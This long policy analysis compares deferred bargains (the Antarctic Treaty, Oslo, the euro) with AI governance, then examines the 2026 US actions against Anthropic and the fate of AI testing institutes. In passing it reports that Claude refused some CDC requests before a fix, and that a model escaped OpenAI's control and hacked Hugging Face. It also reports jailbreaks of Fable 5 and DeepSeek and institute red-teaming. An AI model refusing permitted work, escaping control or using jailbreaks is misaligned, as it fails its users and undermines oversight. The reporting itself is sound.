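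The Antarctic Treaty froze territorial claims, but countries can still gain influence through research. Countries that join later get a vote only while they do substantial research in Antarctica. In 1996 the White House reported that America's year-round stations protected its position on sovereignty and gave it a decisive role in the treaty system. Countries therefore have a reason to compete through science, and richer ones can afford more of it. American stations have 1,399 beds, more than twice as many as Argentina's, which have the second most.

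Delay has been less neutral in the Southern Ocean, where a separate commission manages fishing and also needs every member's consent. Muntean writes that all its members except China and Russia agree that three new marine reserves are needed. Heath (2026) reports in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* that in November 2026 the commission failed to create one for the tenth year running. Boats can keep fishing in the proposed areas while the talks continue, so members who oppose the reserves lose nothing by waiting.

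Delay has the opposite effect on mining. In 1988 the treaty's members negotiated rules that would have allowed commercial mining, but France and Australia refused to ratify them. In 1991 the members agreed on a ban instead. The United States wanted the ban to expire but gave way, so a country that wants to mine must now persuade the others to lift it. Both bodies need consensus and have many of the same members, but deadlock helps the users of one resource and the protectors of the other.

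The wider system shows signs of weakening. The United States submitted four working papers to the treaty's members in 2024 and none in 2025, according to The Strategist, an Australian policy site. It is too early to say whether this reflects lost interest in the bargain itself.

### The Oslo Accords

In September 1993 Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) signed the first of the Oslo Accords, agreeing to set up Palestinian self-government in parts of the West Bank and the Gaza Strip, which Israel had occupied since 1967. They postponed the questions that divided them most. The agreement, reproduced in the *Letter dated 8 October 1993 from the Permanent Representatives* (United Nations, 1993), lists these as Jerusalem, refugees, settlements, security arrangements, borders and relations with neighbouring countries. Talks on them were to begin by the start of the third year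 of a five-year interim period.

The two sides also agreed that interim agreements should not prejudice the final outcome. The Antarctic negotiators had gone further by agreeing that activities, too, would have no effect on the claims. A second accord in 1995 barred either side from changing the status of the West Bank and Gaza before the final talks. But Israeli governments held that building homes in settlements did not change the territory's legal status, and no neutral body had the power to rule on the question.

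*30 Years After Oslo*, by Peace Now, an Israeli group that opposes the settlements, puts the number of settlers in 1993 at about 110,000 in the West Bank and 140,000 in East Jerusalem. Israel's statistics office gave a similar figure of 116,300 for the West Bank and Gaza together at the end of that year, according to DW's *Israeli-Palestinian Oslo Accords leave a complicated legacy*.

Figures for the interim period are harder to find. Palestine Water Alliance's *Context*, an advocacy page, puts the number of settlers at 231,200 at the time of the accords and 365,000 by 2000. If that is roughly right, the number grew by more than half while the parties were supposed to be negotiating the future of the land.

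By 2023, about 465,000 settlers lived in the West Bank and 230,000 in East Jerusalem, according to Peace Now. The European Union's *2025 Report on Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank* (2026) puts the combined total at over 750,000. In 2025 the Israeli government approved 54 new official settlements, the most in any year on record. Of these, 14 were entirely new, 26 were outposts that settlers had built without permission, and 14 were existing neighbourhoods that became separate settlements.

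Palestinians and Israelis disagree about why the Oslo process failed. In an interview for The Conversation's *Hanan Ashrawi and Yossi Beilin on what happened after the Oslo Accords*, the Palestinian politician Hanan Ashrawi thinks the PLO sent unprepared negotiators who believed they were going home to build a state. She says they signed a "seriously flawed agreement" that let the occupier keep the power to approve what happened.

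Amir Avivi, a retired Israeli general, gives a very different account in Ynetnews' *30 years later*. He argues that Palestinian groups were building up the means for armed attacks from the start, that Israel kept expanding the agreement when it should have stopped, and that the result was devastating attacks.

Yossi Beilin, the Israeli politician who started the secret talks, blames the failure to reach a final agreement. In On Point's *The legacy of the 1993 Oslo Accords* (2023), he compares the accords to a rope bridge that was built to last five years but that people drove on for thirty. He also told O'Callaghan (2023), in *‘Failed’ Oslo Accords should be scrapped, says key Israeli architect of deal*, that Israel had "abused" them.

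Ashrawi and Avivi agree on very little, but both describe an interim period in which the other side could keep strengthening its position. The Antarctic freeze prevented this. The lack of a freeze can't explain everything, because Jerusalem and the refugees would have been hard to settle even without construction or violence. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Learnings from 25 years of the Israeli-Palestinian Peace Process* lists other causes, including the decline of Israel's peace camp, the election of parties that had opposed the accords, and the weakness of the Palestinian negotiators.

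When the talks failed, the temporary arrangement became permanent. According to The Conversation's *Oslo accords 30 years on the dream of a two-state solution*, the Palestinian institutions that the process created still exist, and Israel still has the control over borders and access to the Palestinian areas that it kept under the accords.

Center for Israel Education's *Oslo Accords Declaration of Principles on Interim Self Government Arrangements* (2012) describes the accords as a kind of futures option for Israel. An option is worth most to whoever controls the asset in the meantime. Israelis who had hoped for a negotiated peace didn't get one, and many Israelis died in later attacks. The clearest winners were the supporters of settlement, many of whom had opposed the accords. Some of their gains were reversed in 2005, when Israel removed all its settlements from Gaza.

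### The euro

The founders of Europe's single currency argued openly about whether to introduce it before economies had converged and governments had agreed on some form of political union. Many German officials thought the currency should come last. French officials tended to believe that it would bring about convergence and political union. In the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, governments set a date for the currency and created an independent central bank. They limited public deficits to 3 per cent of national income and barred members from taking responsibility for one another's debts, but they did not agree on a large common budget or a shared government to run one.

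Romano Prodi, president of the European Commission, put the case for deferral plainly in 2001. He told the *Financial Times* that it was politically impossible to propose new economic powers at that time, but predicted that "some day there will be a crisis and new instruments will be created".

The disputed conduct continued in the meantime. Some governments borrowed heavily, while banks in northern Europe lent freely to the south. In 2003 France and Germany broke the deficit limit themselves and persuaded other finance ministers to suspend the action against them. In late 2009 a new Greek government revealed that the country's deficit was far larger than its predecessor had reported. Lenders demanded higher interest from Greece, and soon from Ireland, Portugal, Spain and Italy. Because these countries had adopted the euro, they could not let their own currencies fall.

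From May 2010, other eurozone governments and the International Monetary Fund lent money to Greece, and later to Ireland and Portugal, in return for spending cuts and economic reforms. The Greek economy shrank by about a quarter. The panic eased only after July 2012, when Mario Draghi, the head of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Weeks later, the bank offered to buy the bonds of governments that accepted conditions. Borrowing costs fell, though the bank never bought any bonds under that programme.

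The political scientists Erik Jones, Daniel Kelemen and Sophie Meunier called this pattern "failing forward" in 2016. Governments that want different things agree only on what all can accept, which leaves the system incomplete. The gaps lead to a crisis, and the governments respond with another partial reform that gets them through it but leaves new gaps. Jones and colleagues accept that this has preserved the euro and deepened integration. But they consider the economic results catastrophic for people in several member countries, and they think constant crises erode public support for the European Union.

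On a more favourable reading, Prodi was right. During the crisis, governments created a permanent rescue fund and agreed to put large banks under a common supervisor, neither of which they would have accepted in 1992. In 2020 they agreed to borrow jointly to pay for recovery from the pandemic. No country has left the euro, and membership has grown from 11 to 21. If governments had insisted on settling the question of political union before creating a currency, the euro would probably not exist.

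Supporters and critics largely agree about what happened but disagree about whether it was worth it, which depends partly on where one lives. Under the Maastricht rules, each government was responsible for its own debts unless governments agreed otherwise, so the countries with money to lend could set most of the terms. Investors who fled southern Europe also bought German bonds, which lowered Germany's borrowing costs. Economists at the Halle Institute for Economic Research estimated in 2015 that this had saved the German government more than €100 billion in interest since 2010. German taxpayers had taken on risks through the rescue loans, but the delay had hurt Greeks far more.

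### What separates the cases

The three bargains compare as follows:

| | Antarctic Treaty | Oslo Accords | Euro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared instrument | Military ban, inspections and joint decisions | Palestinian self-government in parts of the territory | A currency and a central bank |
| End left open | Who owns the continent | Borders, Jerusalem, settlements and refugees | Whether to share budgets, debts and a government |
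| Did the disputed conduct change the bargain? | No, because activity can't support a claim | Yes, as settlements and armed groups grew | Yes, as governments and banks built up debts |
| Who ran it | All voting members, by consensus | Israel controlled borders and access, and a Palestinian authority ran some areas | An independent central bank, with lender governments setting many terms in the crisis |
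| What happened if talks failed | Claims stayed frozen | The interim arrangement continued | Each government owed its own debts |
| Whom delay favoured | Nobody in particular, on ownership | Supporters of settlement | Lender countries, in 2010 to 2012 |

The freeze seems to matter most, because it largely determines whether waiting hurts both sides equally. The dispute over marine reserves supports this, since delay in the same region stopped being neutral as soon as the disputed activity could continue. Neutral administration helps less than one might expect. The European Central Bank belonged to no single government, yet the rule about debts still gave lenders a stronger position. Giving every member a veto protects the weaker side from a hostile controller, but it also lets any member who prefers the status quo block change.

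AI policy has nothing like the freeze that protected the Antarctic bargain, because companies keep training more capable models while the camps defer their argument. A rule modelled on Article IV would do little good, because governments can ignore a research station when they decide who owns the ice, but they can't ignore a model that their hospitals and armies already use. If talks about goals fail, development continues by default, which favours accelerationists over people who want restraint. Whoever holds office would run most of the shared tools, without needing the other camps' consent. A cap on the largest training runs would pause the disputed conduct until the camps reached a decision, but it is also much of what the restraint camp wants, so the others would see it as defeat. Antarctica's claimants could accept a freeze because each of them feared what the others might do without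 one.

The comparison is weak partly because three cases can suggest which features matter but can't show how much each one contributes, especially when the cases differ in so many other ways. Antarctica was also an unusually easy place to postpone a dispute because it had no native population and nobody had found a profitable way to extract its minerals. Low stakes may explain both why the countries accepted Article IV and why the peace has lasted. Governments might have refused to sign if they had expected a decisive advantage from occupying the continent, and governments that expect one from AI might refuse a similar agreement.

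The comparison with Oslo may also be too pessimistic. A new AI model can supply evidence on the factual disputes that divide some of the camps, whereas a new settlement provides little evidence about who should own the land. Gains in territory are also more likely to come at the other side's expense than gains in technology, since a medical discovery made with AI can benefit every camp. But if development produces something irreversible, the evidence may arrive too late for the losing side to use.

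## What happened when the US government turned existing powers on AI developers in 2026?

In 2026 the Trump administration twice used older laws against Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In the winter it declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and in June it used export law to take two of its models offline. Anthropic had called for stronger government powers over AI, so the two episodes give some evidence of how such powers can be used by someone their supporters did not have in mind.

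### A dispute over contract terms

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history, most of it undisputed, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Department of Defense. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

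In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar term into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous killing reliably, and that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not considered when they wrote existing law. Hegseth answered that the military alone decides how to fight within the law, and that no supplier may hold a veto.

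On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second implies that it is essential.

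Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation on social media, adding that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, relying on two laws.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, gave the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. He also wrote that the company had demanded a role in approving operations, become increasingly hostile in the press, and questioned the use of its technology during active fighting. Anthropic replied that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and that the military and its cloud providers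 test each new model first. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that he did not object to the operation in question.

In court, government lawyers described a much narrower ban than Hegseth had announced. They said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. By then, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation.

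### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. Congress wrote the 2010 law to protect military systems from the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The 2018 law is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

In California, Lin blocked the government's actions on 26 March while the case continued, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them, and that Anthropic did not meet the older law's definition of a risk. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose such broad penalties. She also noted that on 4 March, a day after the determination, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were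 "very close" to a deal. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

The government argued that this ruling had no bearing on the 2018 law. On 25 September, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one. Writing for the majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas found ample support for the Pentagon's conclusion that relying on Claude was a security risk. In the majority's view, to "manipulate" a product can mean to control it skilfully, so a company's actions can make it a risk whatever its motives.

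Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that Congress had meant hostile actors who use deception. On the majority's reading, she warned, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes her at length and agrees. (CCIA is a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic.)

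The judges also drew opposite conclusions from the same events. In 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Katsas counted this as evidence that Anthropic's restrictions could get in the government's way. Lin noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

Katsas and Lin also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces Katsas's argument that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused a contract term. Lin answered a similar argument by noting that the restrictions had been in place for two years and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached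 the newspapers. The timing cannot settle this, because Amodei both refused the terms and publicly criticized them in his statement of 26 February.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the judges would agree to rehear it, because the full court had overturned pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it.

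### From a voluntary programme to export controls

The second episode began with an attempt at light regulation. In January 2025 Trump cancelled Biden's AI order, including a scheme under which the Commerce Department would have collected developers' safety-test results. According to Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the scheme was one of the tools that might have revealed the risks the administration later reacted to.

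Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws, changed attitudes in Washington. Officials planned a voluntary programme that would let the government examine leading models for 90 days before release. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says the president dropped this plan after industry leaders argued that it would slow them relative to China. The order he signed on 2 June shortened the period to 30 days and stated that nothing in its section on testing authorised compulsory licensing or advance approval of new models. The programme was not due to be in place until July.

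On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with strict safeguards against misuse. Within days a researcher at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration. Officials then asked Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to *Leviathan Waking*, a Hyperdimensional essay by Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration. Anthropic did not withdraw it, and Ball considered its reasons unclear.

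At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or the more restricted Mythos 5 without a licence. By midnight the company had switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific security reason, but the company understood that the government was worried about the jailbreak. Anthropic considered the jailbreak narrow and no more dangerous than what people could already do with other models. The R Street Institute writes that the same technique worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government left alone. The White House did not address this in its statement to Axios for *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. A spokesman said only that the administration was working with the industry to balance innovation with security concerns affecting America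 and its allies.

Those allies had also lost access, and Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, cited the shutdown as a reason never to depend on a single option. A week earlier, Trump had signed a security memorandum that objected to any company being able to cut off an AI system American forces rely on. Hendrix notes that the government had now made Anthropic cut off friendly governments, some of which were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems.

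### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

US export law also covers some transfers inside the country. Under the rule on *deemed exports*, an American company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States has exported it to that person's home country. For example, a Texas firm that hands a controlled design to a Canadian engineer in the next office has legally exported it to Canada. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign.

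Anthropic therefore could not comply by blocking connections from abroad. It would have had to know each user's nationality, and the R Street Institute points out that people sign up for such services with little more than an email address. Users can also disguise their location. The ban even covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom presumably worked on the models. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips at the State Department and the White House, told Schneider in *Emergency Pod* (2026) that the Biden administration had generally exempted new technologies from the rule on deemed exports because of the rule's effect on American business.

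The order's legality is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rule applies only to a "release" of technology, which usually means handing over something like source code. Fable's users get answers but never see the model's weights or code. Commerce had also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of Fable's answers, which is known as distillation. But the rule on deemed exports exempts the finished form of ordinary software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

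The letter used the Commerce Department's existing power to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has often done this to stop sales of chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. This letter was far broader than any earlier one. It cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a set of countries that includes Russia and China, but applied to all foreigners worldwide.

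A user of the models sued on 23 June. Three days later Lutnick told Anthropic that it could give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted American companies and agencies, including their foreign staff, because "appropriate safeguards are in place". According to an October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, both models returned on 1 July.

### Licensing by another name

On 26 June OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to only a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to limit the release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a wide launch.

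Critics from several camps concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues that the administration was deciding what standards models must meet, who could use them early and when companies could release them. Ball agreed that developers now needed explicit approval. McGuire, who wants AI regulation, also said the voluntary regime was mandatory in effect, but he thought this was "logical" because the danger was real.

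The GPT-5.6 case is good evidence for the charge, because the model's developer changed its plans against its wishes and then waited for permission. But it is only one case, and it came two weeks after the government had taken a competitor's models offline. An ordinary licensing system would also give developers published criteria and a way to appeal. The administration finished its testing framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could secretly name one political party a trusted partner and give it new models before an election, but offers no evidence that this has happened.

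This affects the argument for building modest tools first. Winter and Bullock said that nothing on their list is a major power in itself, and this is true of a voluntary testing programme, since a company can decline to take part. But a company that has just seen Commerce shut down a rival has good reason to treat a request as an order. Whether a new tool is harmless therefore depends partly on the other powers its controller already has.

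### Did supporters of government control change their minds?

During the Pentagon dispute, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen accused the administration's critics of inconsistency, writing that every person who had been "in favor of government control of AI" now opposed it. In June Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI research at Meta, made a similar criticism of Amodei, blaming his warnings about AI for the shutdown.

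Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours who has long argued for government oversight of AI, replied to Andreessen in March that the charge reduces every question about regulation to whether there should be more or less government control (Wiblin 2026). He says someone may want a fire chief to have the power to close streets and still protest if the chief closes them at random and demands bribes from drivers. People can judge both who should make a decision and the decision itself. Wiblin would have had little complaint if the Pentagon had only ended its contract.

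Palmer Luckey, founder of the military contractor Anduril, made a stronger argument for the Pentagon. Even a mild term, such as a ban on targeting innocent civilians, requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian, and he thinks elected leaders should decide this instead of company executives. Wiblin accepts that this argument could justify the Pentagon finding another supplier. He denies that democracy requires a company to do work it considers wrong or face ruin, and he cites a poll in which Americans were almost twice as likely to support such restrictions by companies as to oppose them.

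Wiblin's reply answers the charge of hypocrisy, but it raises a problem for people who want to build governance tools now and settle the goals later. If supporters of government oversight care how officials use a power as well as whether officials have it, then "government oversight" never fully described what they wanted. An agreement to create such oversight would have left out a condition that many of them consider essential.

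Ball puts most of the blame for the June shutdown on missing rules. He imagines a country with a large drug industry but no drug regulator. A company warns that its new cancer drug can kill at the wrong dose, then sells it without using a voluntary government review. When a few patients end up in hospital, officials who have never regulated a drug ban it indefinitely. The real Food and Drug Administration can reject a drug only for reasons that Congress has listed, must explain itself in writing, and faces appeals. Ball does not want to copy that agency for AI, but thinks that procedures of this kind protect companies from political impulses. (He also criticises Anthropic, which he thinks was naive to release Fable without clear approval in the middle of a feud.)

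Ball thinks politicians are reasonably good at deciding what is fair but bad at judging technical matters such as how serious a jailbreak is. In June, officials had little time, little expertise and a grudge against Anthropic. A commenter on the essay doubted that better procedure would have helped, writing that the government might have tested and approved Fable and still acted against the company as soon as someone found a partial jailbreak.

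The Pentagon dispute partly supports that reader. The 2010 law already required officials to consult, to find in writing that no milder measure would do, and to notify Congress. The Pentagon conceded in court that it had made procedural errors, so the rules did not prevent the designation. But they helped Anthropic overturn it, and the court blocked the government's actions within a month. Anthropic lost under the 2018 law, which also has procedural requirements.

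### Three readings

These events can be read as the conversion of old rules to a new purpose, and the supply-chain designation fits that reading well. When the Pentagon first wrote instructions for using the 2010 law, it described the threat as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements. No American company had ever received the designation. What happened with the two laws also supports Mahoney and Thelen's claim that vague rules are easier to convert. The government's use of the law that mentions an "adversary" failed in court, but it has so far been able to use the vaguer law, which mentions "any person".

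A second interpretation is that the government saw a danger and used an option as intended. McGuire comes close to this view of the June episode, crediting the administration with recognising that powerful models need regulation, although he calls its methods chaotic. The Center for American Progress, otherwise a harsh critic, accepts that the action on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. A pause of nineteen days, which officials lifted in stages, also resembles what theorists of option value recommend when harm may be irreversible. The apparent lack of any action on rival models with the same flaw weakens this interpretation.

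The third possibility is that officials stretched old powers because they had no suitable ones. In June no law clearly authorised anyone to delay a dangerous model. The voluntary programme did not exist yet, and the administration had dropped a Biden-era rule that would have added model weights to the list of controlled technologies. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes officials stretching an old framework to cover technologies it does not fit. This explains the odd design of the June order better than the other readings do, because nobody designing a response to a jailbreak would have started with the users' nationality.

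It explains the Pentagon's behaviour poorly. If the government disliked a supplier's terms, it could suitably respond by no longer buying from that supplier, and Amodei had offered to help with the change. Anthropic's lawyer made the same argument at the appeals hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The Pentagon could reply that its contractors would have kept building Claude into military systems, and the appeals court accepted that this was a risk. But that would not explain why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

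For the June episode, the following evidence would help to separate the readings:

| Evidence | Conversion | Option used as intended | Old powers stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials knew on 12 June | They had not asked whether rival models had the same flaw | Tests had shown that Fable was more dangerous | They were worried but had no quick way to test it |
| What Anthropic changed before 1 July | It made political or commercial concessions | It fixed the safeguards | It struck a deal that set no standard for later cases |
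| How officials treat other developers | They spare companies they like | Similar dangers bring similar limits | Treatment varies with whatever power is at hand |
| What happens once a testing programme is running | They keep using export letters against critics | They use the letters only when tests reveal a danger | They seldom need the letters |

Little of this evidence is public. The best clue is that officials also held back GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI had no comparable feud with them. That counts against the idea that the June action was only a way to punish Anthropic. Officials asked OpenAI rather than ordering it, which might reflect favouritism, but OpenAI complied, whereas Anthropic had apparently declined to withdraw Fable. The government could settle some of the remaining questions by publishing its assessment of the jailbreak and its testing framework.

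The readings are also compatible. Officials may have feared a real danger, lacked a proper tool, and been more willing to use a harsh one because they disliked the company.

### Powers older than the AI debate

None of the camps created the powers the government used. Congress passed the supply-chain laws in response to worries about sabotage, and the export law of 2018 covers a wide range of technologies with both civilian and military uses. The only instrument that came from the recent debate over AI, the voluntary testing programme, was not yet running on 12 June. These events can't show that a shared AI agency would go wrong, because no such agency took part. They are better evidence about the government that controlled these powers, which was willing to read its authority very broadly.

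They also show that the earlier calculation about camps A and B was wrong to compare building a tool with having nothing, because a camp that refuses to build may still face a hostile government with broad powers. Camp A had a 20 per cent chance of controlling the tool and could expect to lose 1.64 by building it. Suppose that existing powers already let the controller do half of what the new tool would allow in normal times, for good or ill. In normal times, the tool then adds a gain of 3 for the controller's camp and a loss of 4 for the other. If the tool's value in an emergency is unchanged, A can expect to gain 0.18 by building it, so it should build.

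But the new tool might also make the old powers easier to use. An agency that tests models will find more jailbreaks than Amazon's researchers do, and a future commerce secretary could cite each one as grounds for another letter. Careful officials would order fewer mistaken shutdowns and more justified ones, but officials who wanted to punish a company would have more pretexts.

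## Whose goals has AI governance capacity served so far?

Unlike the older laws that the government used against Anthropic, some tools were requested by people in the AI debate. Four of these have existed long enough to examine: government testing institutes, export controls on chips, protection of model weights, and state laws on transparency and whistleblowers. All four had backers in several camps.

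It is easier to find out what officials did with a tool than whom it helped, because a tool served a camp's goals only if it changed events in the way that camp wanted. American companies have built far more capable models since the testing institutes opened, for example, but they would have done so without the institutes.

### Testing institutes

Britain and the United States announced their institutes within days of each other in November 2023, around the time of the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. People worried about catastrophic risks had pressed for such bodies, and leading developers agreed to let the institutes test their models. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that the British institute grew out of a taskforce with £100 million of public money. Its founding mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity"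 from rapid advances in AI.

The American institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency inside the Commerce Department. In May 2024 the department based the institute's strategy on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The department wanted the world's AI rules to come from "societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust".

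Both countries then changed governments, and each new government renamed its institute. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although Kraus notes that in 2023 it had promised to study bias and misinformation. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and gave the centre six duties, none of which includes the word "safety".

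| | American institute | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose at founding | Advance the science of AI safety | Minimise surprise from rapid advances in AI |
| Purpose now | Act as industry's main contact in government for testing and research | Give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI |
| What its leaders added | Assessments of rival countries' models, and resistance to foreign regulation of American technology | A team on criminal misuse |
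| What its leaders dropped | Safety as the organising aim | Bias and freedom of speech |

In autumn 2026 CAISI got its third name, after President Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Dinner (2026), in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*, found that NASA was rushing to comply. The mission statement in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats Lutnick's six duties almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

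Much of the technical work survived all this. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, described the 2025 change as the same core mission under a new name. CAISI still tests models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making biological and chemical weapons. In May 2026 it agreed to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also continued, but officials had renegotiated them to fit Lutnick's directions and Trump's AI Action Plan. In November the centre sought comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, the extra ability that AI gives someone attempting a task such as making a weapon (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven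 Uplift* (2026)).

The main addition was the study of Chinese models. In September 2025 CAISI reported that, when testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. According to NIST's list of the centre's work, it later assessed another DeepSeek model and two from the Chinese company Z.ai.

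Someone who fears dangerous AI has as much reason to want these results as someone who fears China. But the centre has become much quieter about American models. In 2024 it and its British counterpart published joint tests of American models. In June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The centre still published its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on 17 September, so the Associated Press's report in November that it had stopped publishing its research (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)) is too sweeping. If the ban now covers only American companies, the public will seldom hear about a model's flaws unless they embarrass China. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

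Politicians have also closely controlled CAISI's leadership. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of that company. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, and NIST's director took over as acting head (Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House asked the centre's staff in the autumn to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear this will lead the centre to soften its findings to suit the industry, while others expect it to bring the centre more influence and money.

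Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June shutdown, and that Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. But the tests seem to have had little influence on the shutdown decision, according to Transformer. Cabinet members, presidential aides and business leaders fought over that decision instead. Leicht's *Locked Down* reports that after OpenAI lost control of a model that then hacked the AI company Hugging Face, two private research groups, Redwood Research and METR, got the job of finding out what had gone wrong.

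The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer puts it at $15 million by including half of a two-year $10 million loan. It reports that Britain spends almost six times as much and employs more than three times as many people. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. The think tank IFP estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under the Action Plan.

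Congress may give it somewhat more. In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously to establish the centre in law, with $20 million a year until 2032 (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. The committee's senior Democrat would have supported the amendment, according to FedScoop.

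CAISI's defenders support it for different reasons. Obernolte said the Hugging Face attack showed the urgency of its mission. Another Republican, Senator Ted Budd, asked the White House to let it publish again and praised it for exposing weaknesses in Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026)). OpenAI has also asked for more money for it.

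The British institute has been steadier. The UK AI Security Institute reports that it had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025. Developers use its findings to repair their safeguards. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold from one generation of models to the next, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on their mid-2026 models list flaws found by the British institute and none found by CAISI.

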